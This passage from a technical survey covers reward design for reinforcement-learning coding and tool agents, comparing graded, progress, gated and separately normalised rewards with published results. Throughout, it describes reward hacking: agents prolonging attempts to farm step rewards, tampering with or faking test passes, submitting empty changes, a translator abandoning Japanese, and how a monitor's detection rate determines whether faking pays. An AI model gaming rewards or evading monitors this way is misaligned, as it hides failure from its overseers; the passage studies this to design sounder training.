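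Yang and colleagues based their terminal agent's reward on the number of assertions passed at the end, divided by 20, rather than the share passed. Passing 10 of 20 assertions earned 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 earned 0.1. They chose the count because they had tried to give harder tasks more assertions, each representing roughly the same amount of work. The choice mattered because their method didn't compare attempts in groups. Under GRPO it would make no difference, since dividing every reward in a group by the same number leaves the advantages unchanged.

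The median task had 4 assertions and the longest about 35. Each passed assertion added 0.05 to the reward, so a complete solution to the median task earned 0.2, less than a failed attempt that passed five assertions on a longer task. The reward included no bonus for finishing. If the suite's last assertion checks that users can't download each other's data, an agent trained this way loses only 0.05 by ignoring it.

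An agent can't raise its final count of passing assertions by breaking and repairing things, but it has a reason to keep working as long as another assertion might pass. In experiments with 27-billion-parameter models, attempts grew longer without levelling off. A length penalty didn't solve this, and in one version attempts grew beyond 50 turns. In the main run, with a 122-billion-parameter model, attempts grew from about 10 turns to 21 and then levelled off, while the benchmark score improved. The final model averaged 94 turns per benchmark task, compared with 31 before reinforcement learning. On six tasks it failed to solve, it used 164 to 473 turns before running out of time.

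Longer attempts don't always mean that the agent is farming rewards. In another of the team's runs, a configuration error caused summarisation of the agent's full history to fail 98.3 per cent of the time. The agent forgot what it had done and repeated it, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

The team mainly guarded against gaming by having a language model audit the tasks before training. The model rejected tasks with leaked tests, shortcuts, hidden requirements or tests too weak to check the goal. The tests ran in the environment that the agent controlled, with no check for tampering. Tests still need protection under a graded reward, which gives an agent that can tamper with them 20 separate results to falsify.

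Counting passed assertions also didn't make GRPO work in Yang and colleagues' brief trial. The model solved 46 of 89 benchmark tasks after 10 training steps and the same number after 20. The team attributes this to groups in which every attempt gets the same result. That explanation is plausible even with a graded reward, because a task with four assertions has only five possible scores.

### Progress through known correct states

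A count of final assertions ignores work that no assertion checks. Hu and colleagues, at Adobe Research and the University of California, Los Angeles, avoided this by building tasks backwards from a known answer. A generator program creates a complete, correct result, such as the tables of a shop's sales database. It then produces input files from that result and damages them in known ways, for example by duplicating or deleting records. The agent has to recover the correct result from the damaged files, and the training program compares its work with the hidden original after every turn.

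Each task has a set of checkpoints, with a median of eight. A program gives each checkpoint a score between 0 and 1, capped at the lowest score among the checkpoints it depends on. A correct sales summary therefore earns nothing if the table of individual sales is wrong. The potential Φ is the weighted average of these scores, and the reward for an attempt is

(1 if the submitted work passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(final state).

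The 0.25 × Φ term is the sum of the changes in progress, so Hu and colleagues could credit each change to the turn that caused it. Each turn's credit is the total reward from that turn onwards, compared with the same total at the same turn in other attempts. They deliberately kept the final potential. In a test with 192 attempts at 12 versions of the database task, no attempt earned the reward for passing, so with that reward alone, none of the 24 groups would have produced an update. With progress included, rewards differed within every group. One attempt had built the complete database but never submitted it.

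A successful attempt always earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25, so an agent never gains on a single attempt by giving up success for progress. Over many attempts, however, a policy that succeeds less often can still earn a higher average reward. Suppose one policy passes 10 per cent of the time and gets 90 per cent of the way when it fails, while another passes 20 per cent of the time and makes no progress when it fails. The first averages about 0.33 and the second 0.25. Hu and colleagues show that this can happen only when the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

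They also tested the progress score against 14 ways of gaming it, such as copying the input, submitting an empty result or hard-coding an answer. A task entered the training set only if all 14 attempts scored zero. The program that measures progress shares no code with the one that checks the final result, so a bug in one doesn't automatically affect the other. These precautions cover only the tricks the team thought of, but they are more thorough than those behind most step rewards.

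The team compared several rewards by training a 9-billion-parameter model and testing it on 18 long computing and mathematics tasks, with five attempts at each. All the progress rewards in the table include the reward for passing.

| Reward | Mean score | Mean of best scores in five attempts | Tasks fully solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Final success only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1 |
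| Current level of progress at every turn | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Change in progress, one baseline for all turns | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Change in progress, separate baseline for each turn | 0.29 | 0.40 | 2 |

Every progress reward raised the mean score, while training on final success alone didn't. But the advantage in complete solutions was only one task, and the team reports only one training run per reward. Training on final success also took nearly twice as much computing time per step, probably because the program kept discarding groups of attempts that had all failed and sampling new ones.

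A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, also improved after training with the method, from 4 to 10 per cent on 18 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. There was no version trained only on final success, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the reward and how much from the new tasks.

The export feature is less suited to this approach, because programmers can build it in many correct ways and a hidden original covers only one. The designer could still compare the spreadsheet the agent's code produces with a correct one, checking first the column names, then the rows, then the filtered rows. That would measure progress without requiring a particular design for the code.

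### Checking every move

In some tasks, a program can judge each action separately. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* tests this in three games. In Sudoku, a move earns 1 if the digit matches the puzzle's unique solution. In Minesweeper, where players try to uncover squares without hitting hidden mines, a program calculates each square's probability of hiding a mine. A move earns 1 if it uncovers a square with the lowest probability or marks a square that is certain to hide a mine. In noughts and crosses, the program searches ahead and rewards the move with the highest estimated value. The training method compares each move only with moves at the same turn in other attempts.

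The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with this reward, with a reward for the final result, and with step scores estimated by playing out the rest of the game several times. The table shows the share of puzzles the model solved.

| Training reward | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| Final result | 48.4% | 3.9% |
| Estimates from playing on | 34.7% | 2.3% |
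| Check on every move | 56.3% | 10.4% |

In both puzzles, rewarding estimated step scores worked less well than rewarding the final result, so more frequent rewards weren't enough to improve performance. The researchers also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the error in the average update grows at most in proportion to how often the checker is wrong. An unreliable checker can therefore cancel the benefit of frequent rewards. The reported uncertainty comes from repeated tests of the trained models, so it doesn't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

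These rewards aren't changes in a potential, and the rule for Sudoku would reward an agent for entering the same correct digit twice unless the game forbids it. Comparing moves only at the same turn removes one incentive to prolong the game, because an early move gets no credit for later rewards. But the agent can still learn useless moves that the checker accepts. A coding agent has no solver to identify the best next edit. A compiler can check that each edit leaves valid code, but the agent could pass that check by adding blank lines.

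### Judging progress with a language model

Where no such program exists, a language model can estimate progress. The method in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* prompts a model for a score on a 20-point scale, then averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. If the model gives 12 a probability of 0.6 and 13 a probability of 0.4, the result is 12.4. The method can repeat this several times and with different criteria, then average the results.

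The finer scores remove ties, which affected about 27 per cent of comparisons between terminal attempts when a judge gave a single whole-number score, but some of the new distinctions are wrong. In one example, a correct and a faulty attempt at speeding up a database query were compared 100 times. With single whole-number scores on a five-point scale, the correct attempt scored higher 12 times and the two tied 88 times. With averaged probabilities on the same scale, the correct attempt scored higher 69 times and the faulty one 31 times. A 20-point scale changed this to 77 and 23. Training would get more information from the averaged scores, but some updates would be in the wrong direction.

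To see whether the scores follow progress, the researchers scored attempts at terminal tasks after each step. The rank correlation between step number and score was 0.85 for successful attempts and 0.77 for failed ones. Failed attempts can include real progress, but such a small difference suggests that the score partly reflects how much work the agent has done.

The researchers then used the score to train a robot. At each step, the robot received its usual reward plus a multiple of its current progress score. It reached the same success rates in little more than half as many steps as with the usual reward alone, and its final success rate was higher (76 against 69 per cent, averaged over five runs). On mathematics problems, where the model received one score for its whole solution, the reduction in steps was only about 10 per cent.

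This robot reward depends on the level of progress, so an agent can keep earning it by staying where it is. Suppose the coding agent earns 0.05 times its progress score at every call. If it reaches a score of 0.9 and then makes 50 unnecessary calls, it earns another 2.25. Hu and colleagues saw a related problem when they rewarded the level of progress at each turn. Attempts became longer, and more of them ran out of room before submitting anything. The robot's success rate rose despite this incentive, but a coding agent with 100 calls has more opportunity to delay.

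If the reward is the change in the score, an agent gains nothing by waiting. The training program should score each state once and reuse that score to calculate the next change, so that the judge's random errors in the middle of an attempt cancel in the total reward. They don't cancel if the program scores the state again for each calculation. Neither method corrects a judge that consistently scores activity as progress.

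### Scoring an attempt by its worst step

Adding up step scores creates another incentive, because an agent can raise the total with extra steps that look good. *Stop Summation* (2025) proposes using the lowest score instead. It applies this to process reward models, which are models trained to score individual reasoning steps, and maximises the expected value of

min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ),

where r₁ to rₙ are the scores of the steps in one solution.

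Suppose one solution has steps scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, and another has three steps each scored 0.6. The first has the higher total, 2.8 against 1.8, although one of its steps is almost certainly wrong. The new rule compares the lowest scores, so it ranks the second solution higher, 0.6 against 0.1. Adding more steps scored 0.9 would raise the first solution's total but not its lowest score.

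Scoring an attempt by its lowest-scoring step suits a mathematical proof, where one false step can invalidate everything after it. It suits a coding agent less well, because the agent often learns from a failed command and corrects its mistake. One bad early call would limit the score of an attempt that later succeeded. The rule also favours doing very little, since each additional step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. An agent that opened one relevant file and stopped could score well, so the designer would still need a reward for completing the task.

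### Making small rewards conditional on success

Another approach is to withhold the small rewards until the agent has achieved something more important. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* calls this Gated Reward Accumulation. The designer ranks the rewards by importance and sets a threshold, or gate, for the more important one. If an attempt doesn't reach the threshold, the less important rewards count as zero.

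The researchers tested the method on an agent that repaired software in up to 15 turns. The final reward was 10 for a repair that passed the tests, 0 for one that failed them, −1 for submitting without changing any code and −2 for never submitting. At each turn, the agent could also earn 0.1 for a correctly formatted response, 0.1 for a tool call that ran, and up to 0.2 for its choice of tool. In the main experiment, the turn rewards counted only if the agent submitted a change to the code, whether or not the change worked. (The formula in the paper would also exclude changes that fail the tests, but the description and the experiments include them.)

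Simply adding all the rewards together can favor an agent that never submits a repair. An agent that makes 15 well-formed shell calls and never submits earns 6 − 2 = 4, while one that submits a wrong repair at its fifth call earns only 2. The researchers found that an agent trained this way repeatedly searched the code with `grep` until it ran out of turns. Its total reward kept rising while its final reward fell.

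The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified for a 3-billion-parameter model that had first imitated a stronger one.

| Training | Submitted anything | Submitted a code change | Solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Rewards added together, 100 steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gated rewards, 25 steps | 67.0% | 23.8% | 0.2% |
| Gated rewards, 75 steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
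| Gated rewards, 100 steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

The gate prevented the collapse, but the agent didn't get better at repairing software. Most of the increase in submissions came from attempts that changed nothing, which rose from 28.0 per cent of all attempts before reinforcement learning to 71.4 per cent after 75 steps with the gate. Submitting no change carries a penalty of 1 instead of 2, so the agent seems mainly to have learned to avoid the larger penalty. On a second benchmark, made up of 50 crashes in the Linux operating system, the share of attempts that submitted a code change rose from 12 to 42 per cent, but the agent still solved none.

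This gate also lets an agent farm turn rewards by delaying its submission once it has made any change to the code. With a limit of 15 turns, these rewards add up to at most 6, which is less than the 10 for a working repair. With the same values and a limit of 100 turns, an agent could earn 40 by making a useless change and using every turn before submitting, compared with 18 for solving the task in 20 turns.

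A stricter gate prevents this, but attempts may rarely pass it. When the researchers counted the turn rewards only for solved tasks, the agent was slower to learn to submit and change code than with an easier gate. At a success rate of 0.2 per cent, only about 1.6 per cent of groups of eight attempts would contain one that passed the stricter gate. With 19.6 per cent of attempts submitting a code change, about 83 per cent of groups would contain one that passed the easier gate.

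A strict gate is more useful for qualities that matter only once the task is done. For the export feature, the designer could count the reviewer model's maintainability score only when all 20 assertions pass, so that clear code can't make up for a broken export. While the agent succeeds in about 1.2 per cent of attempts, only about 0.4 per cent of groups of eight attempts would contain at least two successes for the training program to compare on maintainability. That share would rise to about 96 per cent once the agent succeeds half the time.

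## Setting the weights of frequent and rare rewards

A gate gives one reward strict priority over another. When the designer adds rewards together instead, their weights determine how much of one the agent should give up to get more of another. Hundreds of small rewards could outweigh the reward for a rare success, so the designer might scale each reward by its sparsity. That rule can be interpreted in at least three ways, which lead to very different weights.

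Suppose the coding agent makes 100 calls in every attempt and earns 0.1 for each valid one. On average 90 calls are valid, with a standard deviation of 5, so the reward from valid calls averages 9 per attempt, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The agent passes the hidden suite in 2 per cent of attempts and earns a reward of w for each pass.

### Three ways to scale by sparsity

The designer could make the two rewards contribute equally on average. The success reward would then have to average 9 per attempt, so w = 9 / 0.02 = 450.

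Another option is to make the two rewards vary equally between attempts. A pass-or-fail reward with weight w and success rate p has a standard deviation of w√(p(1 − p)), which is 0.14w when p is 2 per cent. If the frequent reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, the two match when w is about 3.6.

The designer could also make one success worth more than all the small rewards an attempt can collect. A hundred valid calls together earn 10, so w has to be over 10.

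| Success rate | Equal average payout | Equal spread | Success outweighs all small rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 15.8 | Over 10 |
| 2% | 450 | 3.6 | Over 10 |
| 10% | 90 | 1.7 | Over 10 |
| 50% | 18 | 1 | Over 10 |

Weighting two rewards to have equal average payouts keeps the rare one from becoming a negligible part of the total. It also means that the same proportional improvement in either reward adds the same amount to the total. But GRPO and critic-based methods both subtract a baseline, so the average payout has no direct effect on what the agent learns. Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls in every attempt, with 90 valid on average, and succeeds in 2% of attempts. If each valid call adds 0.1, the average from tool calls is 9, and equal payout requires a success weight of 450. If each invalid call subtracts 0.1 instead, the average is −1, and a success weight of 50 would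 match its size. The second scheme lowers the total for every attempt by exactly 10, so the differences between attempts stay the same. The two tool-call rewards therefore train the agent identically, even though the rule gives a different success weight for each.

Equal spread is more relevant to training, because the agent learns from differences between attempts. It prevents variation in one reward from obscuring variation in the other, but it does not account for which reward matters more. With a weight of 3.6, a failed attempt with 100 valid calls earns 10, while a successful attempt with 60 valid calls earns 9.6. The rule also makes success worth less as the agent improves. At a success rate of 50 per cent, a success is worth only ten valid calls. If the standard deviation of valid calls has also fallen from 5 to 1 because the agent has become more consistent, a success is worth only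 two valid calls.

A success reward larger than all the small rewards combined guarantees that a successful attempt always scores higher than a failed one. Its weight also stays the same as the success rate changes. But, as with Hu and colleagues' progress reward, the guarantee doesn't cover averages over many attempts. With a weight of 11 for success and 0.1 for each valid call, a policy that passes 10 per cent of the time with 90 valid calls earns 10.1 on average. A policy that passes 2 per cent of the time with 100 valid calls earns 10.22, so it scores higher although it succeeds only a fifth as often. Making ten extra valid calls worth less than one percentage point of success would require a success weight above 100.

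### What GRPO does to the weights

GRPO already gives rare successes larger advantages. If a share p of a group passes and pass-or-fail is the only reward, each success gets an advantage of

√((1 − p) / p).

A single pass in a group of eight gets √7, or about 2.65, whether it is genuine or false. Four passes in the group would get 1 each, or 4 in total, so the adjustment only partly makes up for rarity.

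When success is the only reward, its weight cancels out. With several rewards, only the ratio of their weights matters within a group. In an example group of eight attempts, four make 95 valid calls each and four make 85, and one of the four with 85 passes the hidden suite. The table shows the advantages for different success weights.

| Success weight | The successful attempt | Failures with 95 valid calls | Failures with 85 valid calls |
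|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 3.6 | +2.40 | +0.05 | −0.86 |
| 11 | +2.62 | −0.25 | −0.54 |
| 450 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

With a weight of 1 on the success reward, GRPO reinforces the successful attempt no more than it reinforces four failed attempts with more valid calls. With a weight of 11, it reinforces the successful attempt more. Raising the weight from 11 to 450 hardly changes the successful attempt's advantage, but it removes almost all the remaining credit for valid calls.

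The weight on success has no effect in a group of attempts that all fail. At a success rate of 2 per cent, about 85 per cent of groups of eight have no success. If four attempts in such a group make 95 valid calls each and the other four make 85, their advantages are +1 and −1, whether the reward for success is 1 or 450. Most updates would therefore train the agent only to make valid calls, even if the reward for each call is tiny and the reward for success is large.

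A small bonus can have a large effect under GRPO, which divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) trained models that can zoom in on part of an image before answering a question. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the zoom tool made a Qwen2.5-VL model call it substantially more often, both on questions it could already answer without the tool and on those it couldn't. GRPO's division probably contributed. If all eight answers in a group are correct and four use the tool, the bonus is the only difference between their rewards, and it produces advantages of +1 and −1.

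### Normalising each reward separately

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, analyse how much each reward influences GRPO's advantages. For uncorrelated rewards and very large groups, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is

(standard deviation of that reward) / (standard deviation of the total).

With a success weight of 1 in the coding example, the correlation is about 0.27 for success and 0.96 for valid calls. Raising the weight to 3.6 brings both correlations to about 0.71.

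MO-GRPO equalises the spreads of the rewards automatically. It calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages. The scale of each reward no longer matters, so a designer can combine a score out of 10 with one out of 100 without converting either.

Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a problem with 50 possible actions and three rewards that measured nearly the same underlying value but contained random noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the two less noisy rewards, while MO-GRPO improved on all three. The experiment also shows that a large spread can come from noise alone. MO-GRPO reduces the noisiest reward's influence to the same level as the others, although that reward deserves much less influence than the most precise one.

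They then trained three small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more. When trained with GRPO, one of the models, Llama 3.2, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. For one sentence, it returned simplified English and received a readability score of 0.99. The table shows Llama 3.2's results on the test set. The last column shows how often a judge model preferred its translations to those of the untrained model.

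| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

For the other two models, the judge preferred the GRPO translations to the untrained model's, and preferred the MO-GRPO translations by a wider margin. The evaluation was automatic, and no people compared the translations.

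Correcting the reward was almost as effective as changing the training method. When Llama 3.2 translated into Chinese, 68.7 per cent of its outputs after GRPO training were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6 per cent after MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for text that a language detector didn't identify as Chinese reduced these figures to 1.2 and 0.6 per cent respectively, and narrowed the gap between the two methods in the judge's preferences from 38.5 percentage points to 2.5. The original readability reward didn't check the language, and no choice of weight would have corrected that.

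Ichihara and colleagues also tested a fixed scale. They measured the average and spread of each reward on an older set of translations, then used those values throughout training. This prevented the collapse into English and did only slightly worse than MO-GRPO. They warn that fixed values can make training unstable when the spread differs between kinds of text. The coding agent's designer would have a similar problem if some repositories had much longer tasks than others.

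### Keeping weights meaningful across groups

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different weakness of GRPO. Suppose two attempts can each earn up to two pass-or-fail rewards. If one attempt earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. (The paper calculates the standard deviation with a divisor of n − 1; dividing by n would give −1 and +1.) If the other attempt earns both rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages, although the difference in reward is twice as large.

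GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) also normalises each reward separately within the group. An attempt that earns both rewards then gets +1.41 instead of +0.71. The method multiplies each normalised advantage by the designer's weight and adds the results. It then rescales the totals across the batch of tasks so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

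The designer applies the weights after normalising within each group, so the weights can affect groups without a success. If success has a weight of 10 and valid calls a weight of 1, the successful attempt in the group of eight above gets about +25.5 before the batch rescaling. In a group where nothing passes, the attempts with more valid calls get only +1. Rescaling divides both values by the same number, so the success remains far more important. With a success weight of 11, GRPO would give the successful attempt +2.62 and the attempts with more valid calls +1.

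Liu and colleagues tested GDPO with the rewards from *ToolRL*, in which Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained language models to choose tools and fill in their parameters. A correctly formatted response earns a format reward of 1. A separate correctness reward, between −3 and 3, measures how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values match a known answer. If the right answer is a single call with two parameters, a response can earn one point for the tool, one for the parameter names and one for each value, and the total is scaled to the −3 to 3 range. Getting one value wrong reduces the correctness reward from 3 to 1.5, which is a bigger loss than the whole format reward. Qian and colleagues chose the range of the correctness reward by experiment. They also report that changing the scale during training helped models progress from simple to complex behaviour.

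The next table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a separate tool-calling benchmark, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

For a 3-billion-parameter model, the gain in accuracy over GRPO was smaller, from 39.2 to 40.9 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute the complete failure on format to unstable training. The relative size of the rewards may also have contributed. When the attempts in a group differ only in format, dividing by the standard deviation scales their advantages to a similar size to those from groups that differ in correctness. Without that step, they stay small by comparison.

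In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to learn. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly all of it within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell. GDPO then recovered more of the lost accuracy than GRPO did. The table shows results on the 2024 AIME, with the share of responses over the length limit in brackets.

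| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO gave higher accuracy and shorter responses than GRPO. No model became more accurate than before training, except that the smallest improved on several easier sets of problems.

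For the 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Halving the weight of an easy reward may therefore have almost no effect. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With this gate, GDPO scored 57.7 per cent on AIME, above the untrained model, and 12.3 per cent of its responses were too long. GRPO with the same gate scored 53.3 per cent, and 29.2 per cent of its responses were too long.

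GDPO's advantage was less consistent on programming problems. With one reward for the share of tests passed and another for length, its average pass rate on four benchmarks was about 2.5 percentage points higher than GRPO's. With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the difference in pass rate disappeared, although GDPO still produced fewer errors and fewer overlong responses. Other developers have begun to use the method. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), for example, describes a search agent trained with a weighted sum of separately normalised rewards.

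Separate normalisation can also exaggerate trivial differences. Suppose seven of eight attempts at the export task make 100 valid calls and fail, while the eighth makes 99 valid calls and passes. The successful attempt gets +2.65 for passing and −2.65 for its one invalid call. Each failed attempt gets −0.38 for failing and +0.38 for its calls. With equal weights, every total is zero, so the agent learns nothing from its only success. A weight of 10 on success would prevent this. The designer still has to decide which rewards matter more after normalisation.

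Differing reward sizes were a problem before GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues cite PopArt, a 2016 method by van Hasselt and colleagues for training a critic when returns differ by many orders of magnitude. PopArt keeps a running average and spread of the returns and trains the critic to predict normalised values, which prevents large returns from destabilising it. Whenever the average or spread changes, PopArt adjusts the critic's last layer so that its predictions stay the same in the original units. If PopArt is applied to a single total, it doesn't change the balance between the rewards in that total, so the rewards for valid calls could still outweigh the reward for success.

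### Weights that worked in games

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, learned from more than 20 weighted rewards. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists them. Here is a selection, with their values at the start of a game and after 30 minutes.

| Event | At the start | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | 5 |
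| Destroying a barracks | 6 | 1.30 |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | 0.49 to 0.97 |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | 1.30 |
| Gaining 1,000 experience points | 2 | 0.43 |
| Own hero's death | −1 | −0.22 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | −0.13 |

OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Players become much more powerful during a game, so later events would otherwise produce larger rewards, and training would neglect the opening. The adjustment applies the idea of equal spread to different periods of the game. It also makes the reward for winning or losing larger relative to the other rewards as the game goes on.

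At the start of a game, winning earned a smaller reward than destroying one barracks, so the weights broke the rule that success should outweigh the small rewards. This was less dangerous in Dota 2 than it would be for the coding agent, because a team wins by destroying the enemy's buildings, and destroyed buildings don't come back. OpenAI also subtracted the opposing team's average reward, so an agent couldn't gain by prolonging a game in which both teams collected equal rewards.

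OpenAI deducted 0.6 for killing an enemy because it found that the gold and experience gained from a kill made kills too valuable. The coding agent's designer could similarly overvalue a repair by rewarding each passing assertion, the share of assertions passed and a reviewer's opinion of whether the feature works. Each reward looks modest, but one repair could earn all three.

A smaller experiment used only the reward for winning or losing. The agent learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently but needed far more training data than with the full set of rewards. The researchers watched its games and thought it played less effectively at the start and had learned to coordinate fights near the end. The run also used a discount factor with a horizon of one hour instead of three minutes, so the missing rewards weren't the only difference.

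DeepMind tuned its agents' reward weights automatically during training for Capture the Flag, a game in which two teams try to take each other's flags. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes a population of 30 agents, each with its own weights for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Each agent learned to maximise its own weighted total. Periodically, the training program compared agents by their estimated chance of beating each other. Weaker agents copied the policy and weights of stronger ones, so weights that led to more wins spread through the population. The program then randomly raised or lowered some of the copied weights by 20 per cent.

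Agents rewarded only for winning or losing learned nothing. An agent trained against itself with the game's standard points, including 6 for capturing a flag and 1 for picking one up, improved but remained weaker than strong human players. The full system, which combined learned reward weights with a new network design, won more often than strong humans.

One comparison better isolates the effect of the learned reward weights. In a version of the game without opponents, pairs of agents from a population trained on the standard points captured 14 flags per match on average. Pairs with the same network but trained with learned reward weights captured 23.

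This approach needs many final results. Each agent played about 450,000 training games, and the game itself determined the winner. For the export task, the designer could train several copies of the agent with different weights and keep those that pass the hidden suite most often. But training a large model costs too much to repeat 30 times, so there would be only a few copies to compare. Selecting them by the suite would also favour any weights that led the agent to fake its results.

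### Fading the small rewards

Small rewards are most useful before the agent can earn the final one, so a designer can reduce their weights during training. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Kimi team at Moonshot AI, introduces a system in which one model, the orchestrator, splits a task into parts and gives them to subagents that work at the same time. In a post about the model, Kimi describes two small rewards for the orchestrator. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) writes the full reward as

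r = r_perf + λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish,

where r_perf is the result of the task and λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights of the small rewards.

Early in training, the orchestrator tends to do everything itself, so the parallel reward encourages it to create subagents. But it could then earn this reward by creating many subagents without dividing the task sensibly. The finish reward, for completed subtasks, is meant to prevent this. According to Kimi, both weights fall to zero during training, so by the end the orchestrator earns a reward only for the task.

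*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* calls this the clearest acknowledgement, among the systems it covers, that such rewards help at first but do harm if they are kept. It also says Kimi hasn't published enough detail for anyone to reproduce the method. The paper describes r_parallel as a reward for genuine speed-up over working serially, while Kimi's post describes it as an incentive to create subagents. The difference matters because an orchestrator can game a count of subagents much more easily than a measured speed-up. Kimi's post doesn't compare fading the weights with keeping them constant, so the benefit of fading them is plausible but unmeasured.

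The coding agent's designer could reward valid calls until the agent averages, say, 98 out of 100, then reduce that reward to zero. Under standard GRPO, a gradual reduction would have much less effect than it seems to, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group. In a group where every attempt fails, a reward of 0.001 per valid call gives almost the same advantages as 0.1. Valid calls would keep their full influence on these groups until the reward was almost exactly zero, then lose it suddenly. With GDPO, the designer can reduce the weight after normalising within the group, so the influence of valid calls declines gradually as long as each batch contains some successes.

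An agent may keep a habit after the reward that produced it is removed. For example, an agent that learned to open extra files because each call added 0.1 to its reward may continue if those calls don't lower its success rate. The designer should check whether the average number of calls falls after removing the reward.

### Matching the weight to the quality of the check

A larger weight on a rare reward makes both real and faked success more valuable relative to the other rewards. This is an inference from how the rewards add up, as none of the experiments above varied both a reward's weight and the reliability of its check.

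Suppose the designer adds a monitor that looks for faked passes. An attempt that the monitor flags loses the reward for success and pays a penalty of P. If the monitor flags a share d of faked passes, faking earns an average of

(1 − d)·w − d·P.

This is negative only when d exceeds w / (w + P). With a penalty of 5 and a success weight of 3.6, the monitor has to catch more than 42 per cent of faked passes to make faking worse than an ordinary failure. With a weight of 11 it has to catch 69 per cent, and with a weight of 450 almost 99 per cent. A monitor that deters faking under one weighting rule could therefore be nearly useless under another.

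The designer could raise the penalty P along with the success weight w, but the monitor will also flag some honest work. An honest pass earns a positive reward on average only if the monitor flags fewer than w / (w + P) of honest passes. That fraction must also be below the monitor's detection rate, so that fakes lose reward on average. If the monitor catches 60 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest passes, a penalty of 5 allows success weights from about 0.3 to 7.5. A weight of 11 would need a penalty of more than about 7.3.

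These calculations compare average rewards, but GRPO limits the advantage of a lone success in a group of eight to 2.65. Raising the weight from 11 to 450 therefore wouldn't make a lone false pass much more influential in that group. However, the higher weight would make the penalty almost irrelevant in any group where some attempts passed without being flagged.

Ichihara and colleagues write that equal weights can cause problems in their own method when reward models differ in reliability, and they suggest using the weights to express confidence in each reward. For the export task, a test suite that people have deliberately tried and failed to game should have a larger weight than one nobody has tried to game. The reviewer model's score should have less weight than either suite until the designer has compared it with human ratings.

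The designer can often make success outweigh the small rewards by shrinking them instead of raising the large one. If a valid call earns 0.01 instead of 0.1, all 100 calls earn at most 1, and a success weight of 1.1 outweighs them. With a penalty of 5, the monitor now has to catch only 18 per cent of faked passes, though it must also flag fewer than 18 per cent of honest ones. If someone later finds a way to fake the export, the designer should repair the suite before changing the weight, because a lower weight would also reduce the reward for a real export.

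## Assigning credit over short and long spans

The training method can cancel the effect of well-chosen reward weights. In the coding example, a weight of 11 for passing the hidden suite outweighs 100 valid calls at 0.1 each, but only if late rewards count in full. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its value, and one 500 steps away for 0.7 per cent. With γ = 0.999, the reward 500 steps away counts for 61 per cent.

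### What discounting does to a large final reward

The table shows what the coding agent's rewards are worth at its first call if all its calls are valid and it passes the suite at the last one. For a longer task of 500 calls, the success weight is 55 so that, before discounting, success still outweighs all the valid calls combined.

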